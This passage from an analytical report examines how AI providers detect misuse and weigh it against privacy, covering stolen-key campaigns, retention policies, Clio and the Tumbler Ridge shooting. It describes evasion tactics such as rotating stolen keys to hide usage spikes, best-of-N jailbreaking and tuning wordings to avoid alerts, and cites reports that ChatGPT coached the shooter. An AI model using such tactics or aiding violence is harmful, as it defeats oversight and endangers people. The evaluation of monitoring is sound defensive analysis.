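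Anthropic describes the damage from its hacking cases in detail but mostly doesn't say how it first learned of them. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist ran the attacks for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

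The activist switched between stolen keys so that the requests would blend in with the key owners' own. This weakens two protections described in earlier sections. Customers are less likely to notice an unusual bill if the thief spreads the cost over many of them, and a system that looks for spikes in each account's activity has smaller spikes to detect.

In another group of cases, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A monitor that reliably flagged such attackers within a day would be very useful against a three-week campaign but would have been too late for that victim. For attacks this fast, blocking requests in real time matters more than investigating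 afterwards.

Even with better classifiers, a provider can't scan traffic it never receives. In one scheme, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. Anthropic had nothing to scan until someone used the stolen logins. A buyer who complained that the answers seemed wrong could have exposed the scheme sooner.

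The report covers only operations that Anthropic caught, so the delays it describes may be shorter than usual. They may also be longer, because an offender whom a classifier stops on the first day is rarely interesting enough for a case study.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it estimated that customers it had found breaking its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic repeated the estimate in an amended filing a week later and reported revenue of $33.242 billion for the period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Those customers had therefore paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

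The 5% to 7% is a share of revenue, and the share of customers who misuse the models could be very different. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers and $1 billion in revenue. Rule-breakers would account for 6% of that revenue if 600,000 of them paid $100 each, or if 600 of them paid $100,000 each. They would make up 6% of customers in the first case and 0.006% in the second. Distillation requires huge numbers of answers, so a few heavy users may account for much of Anthropic's figure.

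The 5% to 7% estimate includes breaches of commercial terms, and it appears to count everything these customers paid, even if much of their use was legitimate. It therefore doesn't measure the share of requests that were harmful.

The figure does show that detection and enforcement take time, because it covers what customers paid before Anthropic restricted or closed their accounts. It can't show how much time. Revenue from rule-breakers depends on how many the provider finds, how much each one spends and how long each one lasts:

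Revenue = customers found × spending per day × days before the ban

If a provider finds 1,000 such customers who each spend $2,000 a day and bans them after 30 days, it would report $60 million in revenue from them. Banning them after 10 days would cut that to $20 million, but so would still taking 30 days and finding only a third of them. A provider that never looked for misuse could truthfully report zero. Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink. It also warned that the estimate may change as it uncovers violations it had missed, so better detection could raise the estimate before faster bans lower it.

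### What a provider gains from looking away

The disclosure allows a rough estimate of how much revenue stricter enforcement could cost. If the same share applied to the third quarter, when revenue was $16.956 billion, rule-breakers paid Anthropic about $850 million to $1.2 billion that quarter. The company's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, so losing all of that revenue at once would have been significant.

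The true cost of banning these customers is smaller, because Anthropic no longer has to pay for the computing that answers their requests. At times it has needed expensive short-term capacity to meet demand, and when computing is that scarce, banning a rule-breaker frees capacity for someone else. EconoTimes also noted that the estimate isn't a forecast of Anthropic's lost business.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company's growth slowed in the quarter it tightened enforcement. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising about 144% the quarter before. Blaming bans for much of the slowdown would require better evidence, because new prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and few companies could more than double their revenue every three months for long.

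Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to stop competitors from copying Claude through fake accounts, because this harms the company itself, whereas a scam letter written with Claude harms a stranger. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that Anthropic's efforts have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The company can measure this only for distillers it knows about, so the real drop could be smaller. A provider could greatly increase its total number of bans by pursuing distillers and people in unsupported countries while doing little more about fraud.

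Other pressures push providers towards enforcement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty gives managers legal room to turn away profitable customers, but it doesn't specify how many investigators they should hire. Scandals and new laws may do more than this duty to increase enforcement.

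### Figures that would allow a comparison

To show how scanning compares with complaints, providers would need to publish different figures, ideally counting serious misuse separately from breaches of contract.

| Figure | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Active accounts, with duplicates grouped by owner | The false positive rate, once they know how many bans were wrong |
| Bans by type of rule | How much of the total is harmful use |
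| What led to each ban: a scan, an investigator, a user's report or an outside tip | How much enforcement each method starts |
| Complaints received, and how many were right | The precision of complaints |
| Time from first violation to first flag, and from flag to ban | Whether delays come from detection or from review |
| A second review of random bans, including those nobody appealed | The precision of bans |
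| Random checks of unflagged accounts | Recall |
| Cases that scanning and complaints both found | A rough total for all misuse |

Random checks of unflagged accounts are laborious and intrusive, as the earlier calculations showed, but a second review of bans would take much less work. Anthropic could review 1,000 randomly chosen bans in about 170 hours, at ten minutes each. If the reviewers found that 3% were wrong, the true share of wrongful bans would probably be between 2% and 4%. The current range is much wider, from 0.37% to about 10.6%.

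Recording what led to each ban would take even less effort, but the provider would have to define it carefully. For example, a classifier may flag an account in March, but nobody may read the flag until a victim complains in April. Crediting only the scan would hide that the provider did nothing until someone complained, while crediting only the complaint would hide that it had already had the evidence for a month. The provider should record the dates of the flag, the complaint and the ban.

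## What monitoring costs in privacy, and designs that reduce it

Reviewing more bans and more unflagged accounts would make providers' figures more useful, but reviewers would have to read more private conversations. People tell hosted models about their illnesses, debts and business plans, and nearly all of them are innocent. Software scans what they write, the provider may store it, and employees may read it. A court or the police can demand the stored copy, and a thief can steal it. People who expect any of this may decide not to ask. A design that solves one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

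### Software and staff as readers

Richard Posner, then an American judge, argued in a 2005 newspaper article that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy just by sorting data, because it isn't conscious. If the software keeps nothing and rarely flags anyone, machine reading seems to be the smallest privacy harm from monitoring. But in a 2020 case about French surveillance law, the EU's highest court held that blanket automated analysis of phone and internet records seriously interferes with privacy, whatever the state does with the results. That case concerned government orders, so it doesn't settle what an AI company may do with its own customers' prompts.

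People object more to human readers than to automated scanning. In 2019 The Guardian reported that contractors checking recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly heard medical conversations and couples having sex. Apple suspended the programme and later made it opt-in.

Most of what an AI provider's reviewers read is also innocent. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, 9,999 of the 10,899 flagged accounts belonged to innocent customers. A more precise scan would reduce how much innocent customers' traffic reviewers read, as well as the number of false accusations.

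### Stored conversations attract other readers

The number of conversations a provider holds at any time is roughly its daily traffic multiplied by the number of days it keeps each one. Anyone who gets into the storage system, legally or not, can access all of them.

The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023 and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT and the API, but not API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no content of theirs to preserve.

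The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep a particular set of data from April to September, though OpenAI no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Removing names protects people only partly, because they often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail to be recognised.

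The case shows that litigants can get access to stored conversations for reasons unrelated to misuse. It is weaker evidence against abuse monitoring itself, because OpenAI keeps consumer conversations mainly so that users can return to them. It would have had most of these conversations even if it had never looked for misuse.

Police can also demand stored conversations. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. Investigators in a child abuse case wanted to identify a suspect who had described his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. Most people would consider OpenAI's disclosure of his data a benefit of storage.

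Breaches expose stored conversations with no such benefit. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chat history. Shorter retention limits how much a thief can copy at once, but it helps less against one who keeps access for months and copies each day's conversations before the provider deletes them.

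### Self-censorship

The best-known evidence of self-censorship comes from Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency could collect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the leaks, depending on the calculation, and comparison groups of articles had no similar drop. Because the study compares trends before and after the leaks, anything else that changed at about the same time could distort the result. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, which would exaggerate the fall.

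In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) used Google search data from the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They had people rate how likely each search term was to embarrass the searcher or cause trouble with the government. Searches for the more sensitive terms, including some about health, fell by a few percent relative to the others. This effect is much smaller than the one Penney found, but it suggests that people also avoided subjects that wouldn't interest a spy agency.

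An experiment can rule out coincidences of timing. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Stoycheff asked 255 American internet users whether they would discuss American air strikes on Facebook, after reminding some of them about government monitoring. The reminder made people less willing to discuss the strikes mainly if they thought the surveillance was justified and believed that their own opinion was unpopular.

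None of these studies involved AI models. A company that can close an account is less frightening than a government that can make arrests, but people also tell chatbots things they would never type into Wikipedia. Even if fear of being flagged led only 1% of 10 million customers to drop one question a month each, 100,000 questions would go unasked each month, and the provider's logs would not show them.

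### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a provider to scan for misuse if it can justify each step. The provider needs a legal basis, usually its "legitimate interests", which applies only if the processing is necessary and users' rights don't outweigh the company's reasons for it. It may collect only the personal data it needs and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. Prompts often contain data about health, religion, politics or sex life, which require a further justification.

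The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a provider might not avoid the rule by having an employee approve every ban that a classifier recommends. The reviewer probably has to be able to disagree with the classifier, which may require reading the conversation, so the rule can increase the number of conversations that people read.

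When a business such as a bank uses a hosted model, the business is normally responsible for its clients' data, and the provider handles that data on the business's instructions. A provider that keeps prompts for its own safety monitoring goes beyond those instructions, and the business has to justify this to its clients and regulators. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes retention by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

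Letting a provider retain data can be awkward for a customer without being illegal. For example, American customers that have signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can send patients' information to some of its services even where OpenAI retains the data. The obstacle is often a promise the customer has made to its own clients.

### What complaints expose

A complaint mostly exposes private information about the accused customer and the person reporting. They may have to give a name and email address, and someone reporting a sexual deepfake may have to send the picture to strangers. If the provider forwards the complaint to the customer, it has to remove anything that would identify the victim to the abuser.

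The earlier examples allow a rough comparison. In the table, scanning flags 9,999 innocent accounts, complaints name 450, and staff read all of them.

| Innocent customers affected | Scanning | Complaints only |
|---|---|---|
| Software scans their conversations | 9,999,000 | 0 |
| Staff read their conversations | 9,999 | 450 |
| The provider stores their conversations | 9,999,000 | 9,999,000 |

Relying on complaints does not reduce the privacy risk in the last row. A complaint can arrive weeks after the misuse, and the provider doesn't know in advance whom it will concern, so it has to keep everyone's conversations to be able to check. A provider could instead scan each request as it arrives and store nothing, which would expose customers to less risk from court orders and theft than acting on complaints with a 30-day archive.

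### The retention dispute of 2026

Until June 2026, approved business customers could use Anthropic's best models under zero data retention (ZDR), which meant Anthropic did not store their prompts. On 9 June Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every platform that offered them. The rule affected organisations with ZDR but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

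Anthropic argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Its examples included data extortion campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through.

In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same. According to Anthropic, customers generally accepted the security argument, but many in regulated industries still found the models difficult to use. To let Anthropic store their data, they had to notify clients and rewrite contracts. They also wanted their own staff to review any flagged material, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports.

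On 19 August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system designed to look for patterns across interactions while keeping ZDR. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers. On 1 September, 12 weeks after its data retention rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and gave eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models until the new system was ready. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) described this as backing away from the rule after pushback.

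OpenAI began introducing its system on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. Anthropic's system entered public beta in November.

Competition clearly helped customers who wanted privacy, but it's less clear that it helped anyone else. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers and three cloud companies, while the people a customer's misuse might hurt had no comparable role. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that even the customers were a self-selected group of large buyers.

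### How the two new systems work

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. This file contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the detection.

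Private Safety Processing also leaves content in the customer's storage. Convective describes the process, based on OpenAI's guide for customers. A classifier or a sampling rule selects an interaction for storage. The system then encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy. If later analysis finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores content on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

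Storing only a sample of interactions protects privacy but makes patterns across them harder to find. Suppose an attacker splits a job into ten requests, the first classifier flags none of them, and the system stores a random 5% of unflagged requests (a hypothetical rate). The system has only about a 9% chance of storing two or more of the ten. Sampling would work much better against best-of-N jailbreaking, because the system would store about ten of every 200 attempts.

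How long a provider stores traffic also affects how much evidence it can combine. In an earlier example, ten requests each doubled the odds that a customer was an attacker, which together multiplied the odds by 1,024 if the requests were independent. If the attacker waits ten days between requests, a 30-day window contains only about three, and the factor falls to about eight. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose the length of its rolling window and never explained why its original rule needed 30 days.

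A provider could avoid some of this problem by keeping scores instead of text. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even under its ordinary zero-data-retention (ZDR) terms. Adding up an account's scores over a year would take very little storage and reveal far less than keeping its conversations. But a score that marks someone as a suspected hacker is itself sensitive. Scores also can't expose misuse when each request is innocent alone and only the combination is suspicious.

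OpenAI's developer documentation now cites the technical white paper the company had promised for September, and refers readers to an appendix for more about a fallback called Private Retention. Under this fallback, OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Nobody reads the logs unless the law requires it. Under a second fallback, Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies were therefore more alike than their August announcements suggested. OpenAI tells the customer in writing before it uses either fallback, which is fair to innocent firms but gives a guilty firm time to stop or move elsewhere.

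Both companies' privacy promises have exceptions. For example, even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images it suspects are child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them, because it has a legal duty to report such material.

### Four designs compared

| Design | Who holds the content | Who sees a flag | Who can punish | What tends to go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
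| Ordinary retention | The provider, often for about 30 days | The provider's systems and approved staff | The provider | Misuse that looks ordinary, or that the attacker spreads over a longer period |
| ZDR with single-request checks | The customer, if it keeps its own copy | The provider, as a classifier result | The provider | Patterns across requests, and misuse that someone reports later |
| Customer-held logs, with alerts to the customer | The customer | The customer | Mainly the customer | Misuse that the customer commits or tolerates |
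| Customer-held keys, with limited signals to the provider | The customer, or the provider in encrypted form | The customer in full, and the provider by type and severity | The provider and the customer | Patterns among requests that the system didn't store, and cases too unclear to judge without the text |

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards follows the third design, in which the provider can still block individual requests as they arrive. Private Safety Processing follows the fourth.

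The last two designs may also have trouble with an attacker who uses many customers' stolen keys, as the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's threat report did. Each victim's storage would hold only a small part of the attack. Both companies want to find misuse spread over several accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether its system can compare the records of unrelated customers.

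### When the customer reviews itself

Sending alerts only to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. A customer with a stolen key wants to stop the thief, and its security team can quickly tell whether a request at 3 a.m. came from an employee. It also has reason to stop an employee who misuses the model against its wishes. It has less incentive to act if the offender is a paying user of its app, and none if the customer itself is the offender.

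Suppose 100 serious cases occur among a provider's business customers and the scan flags all of them. The numbers in this table are guesses.

| Who is responsible | Cases | Stopped if the provider reviews alerts | Stopped if only the customer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen key | 60 | 48 | 57 |
| An employee acting alone | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| A user of the customer's app | 10 | 8 | 5 |
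| The customer itself | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **82** |

Self-review stops slightly more cases overall because customers know their own staff and traffic. But it stops none of the five in which the firm itself is guilty, and those could be the worst, since a company can put more money and people into an operation than a lone employee can. Alerts could even help such a firm, because it could test different wordings and use the ones that don't produce a Safety Case.

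Anthropic limits this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations. A large bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for an extortion gang. But the risk will grow if smaller firms become eligible, and Anthropic is already working to support products that other companies build for eligible customers. A provider could reduce the risk and keep most of the privacy benefit by requiring customers to record how they handled each severe alert, and by sending unresolved alerts to an outside auditor. That would cost money, and the auditor would also see confidential material.

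### Alerts that the provider can't check

OpenAI's design also sends a signal to OpenAI, in case the customer is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI then has to decide what to do without reading the conversation. In the earlier calculations, a second review raised the scan's precision from 8% to 81%. A model can still do that review, but the only people who can read the doubtful cases work for the accused customer.

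Customers can choose to share content with OpenAI when they appeal, and their choice is some evidence of whether they are guilty. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 80 guilty customers and 920 innocent ones, and that 90% of the innocent but only 10% of the guilty agree to share. Of the 164 customers who refuse, 72 (44%) are guilty. That is above the 30% needed to justify a block in the earlier illustration, though the harms assumed there were guesses, as these figures are.

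The calculation disadvantages customers with secrets to protect. A law firm, for example, may be unable to share a client's papers even if it has done nothing wrong. If half of the innocent customers had to refuse, only about 14% of those refusing would be guilty, which is too few to justify blocking a customer for refusing.

A guilty customer might also share an edited record. A provider could guard against this by storing a cryptographic hash of each encrypted record. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, so the provider can check whatever the customer later hands over against it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the conversation.

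### Clio and summaries of groups

Providers also want to know how people use their models in general, including ways that no classifier looks for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to learn this without having staff read conversations. It works in several steps:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
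2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster.
4. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Analysts might then see a cluster about debugging websites without seeing anyone's code. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

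Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes by the classifiers that scan its traffic. A model rated how worrying each cluster seemed, and staff compared the ratings with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. If a cluster had a high rating but few flags, the classifiers might be missing something. They had missed some sexual content, for example, when users asked Claude to translate it. Frequent flags in a harmless-looking cluster were probably false alarms, set off by material such as job seekers' CVs, which contain personal details, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.

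This takes less work than reading random conversations to find misuse the classifiers miss, and it exposes fewer people. It doesn't measure recall, because Clio also makes mistakes and may share some of them with the classifiers.

Clio also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, but together they formed a recognisable cluster. For such safety work, Anthropic loosens some of the privacy protections so that authorised staff can trace a cluster to accounts. A lone person asking about a biological weapon might never form a cluster big enough to pass the fourth step. The summaries of individual users that Sumers and colleagues developed later suit such a case better, but they give up the privacy that comes from grouping many users together.

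Clio's privacy depends on models correctly leaving out private details, and Anthropic could only test how often they succeeded. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from a team mostly at Google, describes a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The system adds random noise so that its output would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing:

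P(output with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(output without them) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε at 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so, ignoring δ, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular person's data was in the set could raise that estimate to at most about 2.7% after seeing the output. In tests, the system still produced useful summaries and was better than a pipeline modelled on Clio at resisting a simple attempt to extract private information.

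Differential privacy is unsuitable for catching rare offenders because it hides whether any one person is in the data, and an investigator looking for a single dangerous user needs that information. A provider could use differential privacy to learn that fraud is growing or that a classifier handles translations badly, but would need another method to find the fraudsters.

### Confidential computing

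When a provider promises that its staff can't read customers' content, the customer usually has to trust the provider's access controls. Confidential computing lets the customer rely partly on hardware instead. A special processor keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. A safety classifier could scan conversations inside this protected memory and send out only alerts.

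The customer also needs to know that the program inside is the right one, which remote attestation lets them check. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The customer's key server compares the hash with a list of approved programs and releases the decryption key only if it finds a match. If the provider secretly added a line that copied every prompt to an employee, the hash would change and the server would not release the key.

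In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes using these techniques for safety checks and lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a provider may want to change a classifier within hours of discovering a new attack, but every change produces a new hash. If customers have to approve each change first, the old classifier keeps running in the meantime, but if they approve every update automatically, the hash check protects them much less.

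Attestation also proves only which program is running. Someone still has to read the code to learn whether the program leaks information, and a provider may not want to publish code that would show attackers how its detection works. Letting an independent auditor inspect the code in private would be a reasonable compromise.

In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors, which confidential computing relies on. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so confidential computing protects customers better from a curious employee without that access than from whoever controls the data centre.

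## From a flag to a ban or a police report

After a scan or a complaint draws attention to an account, the provider has to decide what to do, either through its staff or by an automatic rule. The options range from an on-screen warning to a police report, and a bad decision can waste a correct flag or a well-founded complaint.

### The ladder of responses

Providers can choose from roughly seven responses. The second column of the table is a rough guide because providers rarely publish the exact evidence they require.

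| Response | Evidence that can justify it | Cost to an innocent customer | What an offender can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | One flag | Brief annoyance | Ignore it |
| Refusal | The request itself | A lost answer | Reword the request |
| Switch to a weaker model | Several flags on a risky subject | Worse answers | Use another provider's model |
| Identity check | The same, or a request for riskier abilities | Handing over an identity document | Borrow or steal an identity |
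| Suspension | Strong signs of a violation, or of a stolen key | Days without the service | Open another account |
| Ban | A violation that a reviewer has confirmed | Loss of the account and the work in it | Open another account |
| Police report | Signs that the person will hurt someone, or apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | A police visit, a search or an arrest | Act before the police do |

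OpenAI has used two of the middle steps for cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and began sending requests that looked risky to an older, less capable model. Security professionals could verify their identity to get the stronger model back. Verification disrupts their work far less than a ban would, and it gives OpenAI some evidence about who is asking.

Banning a user or reporting them to the police requires more evidence than refusing a request, and a different kind. A provider can refuse a request based on the text alone, because it only has to judge whether the answer would be harmful. To close an account fairly, it needs to know that the account's owner broke the rules, and not someone who may have stolen their key. To decide whether to report a threat, it has to judge what the user is likely to do offline. But it usually has only the user's words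 to go on, and doesn't know whether they own a gun, have hurt anyone before or are writing a novel.

A ban also does much less against violence than against fraud. It takes away a tool that the fraud depends on, at least until the fraudster opens another account. But someone who plans to shoot people can do it without a model, and after a ban the provider no longer sees what they write. If the provider has told nobody else, the evidence it already has stays in its files.

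### Notice and appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic notify users when they close an account, and accept appeals through web forms. Google lets people appeal when they try to sign in to a disabled account. Microsoft emails Azure customers and usually gives them a chance to explain. In the EU, Article 17 of the DSA requires a hosting service to give specific reasons for a suspension or ban. Online platforms must also let users appeal for free for at least six months, and can't decide appeals by software alone. It is less clear how far these rules apply to private conversations with a model.

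An appeal is most useful if the user knows what to contest. If a notice mentions "violent activities" without identifying a conversation, a crime novelist can say little in response. A detailed notice would help the novelist but would also show an offender which wording triggered the classifier. Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users contested in early 2026, so appeals do correct some mistakes.

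Under the company's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), police normally need a warrant to get a user's conversations from OpenAI's American company, except in emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI promises to tell the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or a warning would be dangerous or counterproductive. This promise covers only government demands, so a user whom OpenAI reports on its own initiative may not learn of the report until police arrive, and an appeal to OpenAI cannot undo an arrest.

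### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". Her messages included references to gun violence, and employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to The Logic's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) told the Canadian minister responsible for online harms that company leaders decided the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

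OpenAI's threshold for a police report was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*. The company had seen no credible or imminent planning in the shooter's account.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teaching assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's staff contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after they learned of the attack. Once her name was public, they discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, told Canada's AI minister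 in a letter that OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had missed her.

| Stage | What happened | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the first account | Software flagged it eight months before the attack | Yes |
| Human review | Staff confirmed a violation and considered a police report | Partly |
| Decision about the police | OpenAI saw no credible and imminent plan | No |
| Ban | OpenAI closed the account | It closed the account without stopping the user |
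| Catching the returning user | OpenAI found the second account only after the attack | No |

The first row shows a success for scanning. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have complained about the account, so a company that relied on complaints would probably have missed it. But OpenAI then took no step that could have protected anyone in the town.

OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly. An attack eight months away isn't imminent, and the user may not have had a plan in June. If so, the fault lay in the threshold, which excluded the cases where the police would have had the most time to act.

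The police had dealt with the shooter before over her mental health, and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them. A report could have let officers consider the messages alongside that history, which OpenAI didn't have. But the police already had grounds for concern, which is a reason to doubt that a report would have prevented the attack.

Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. If only ten accounts had looked like this one in June 2025, reporting them all to the police would have been an obvious choice, but if 10,000 had, OpenAI would have been reporting thousands of people who would never hurt anyone.

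### The apology, the new criteria and the lawsuits

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago" to refine its criteria. The company now accepts that a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. O'Leary still described the aim as finding imminent and credible risk, so OpenAI seems to have broadened the signs it looks for without formally dropping the requirement that violence be imminent.

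Global News asked OpenAI when the criteria had changed and got no answer. The date matters because if the change came in, say, October 2025, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old criteria and reported this one four months before the attack. According to *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later offered to review previously flagged accounts. OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.

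In April, Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Victims' families had already filed seven lawsuits in northern California when 30 more followed in September from people who were staff or students at the school, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he accused of walking away from mediation. On 18 September, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that the company had filed dozens of motions to end the cases. Three days later, British Columbia announced its own suit in California over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities.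 The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

Later that month, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). If those reports are right, a much milder safeguard than a ban or a police report also failed, because the model should have refused to help.

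### Arrests in Florida

Anthropic faced a similar decision in September 2026 and did report the user. On 26 September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she said she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers read them and alerted law enforcement, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she had told them that she used AI like a "diary".

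Court records list a felony charge from 30 September for a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism, which carries up to 15 years in prison. As of early October, the charge was pending. The court had appointed her a public defender and set the arraignment, the hearing where a defendant normally enters a plea, for 2 November.

The case may raise an unusual legal question because Florida's statute covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Her lawyer could argue that a private chat with a model involves no other person. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats, so Anthropic's monitoring would mean that another person may view the threat, as the law requires.

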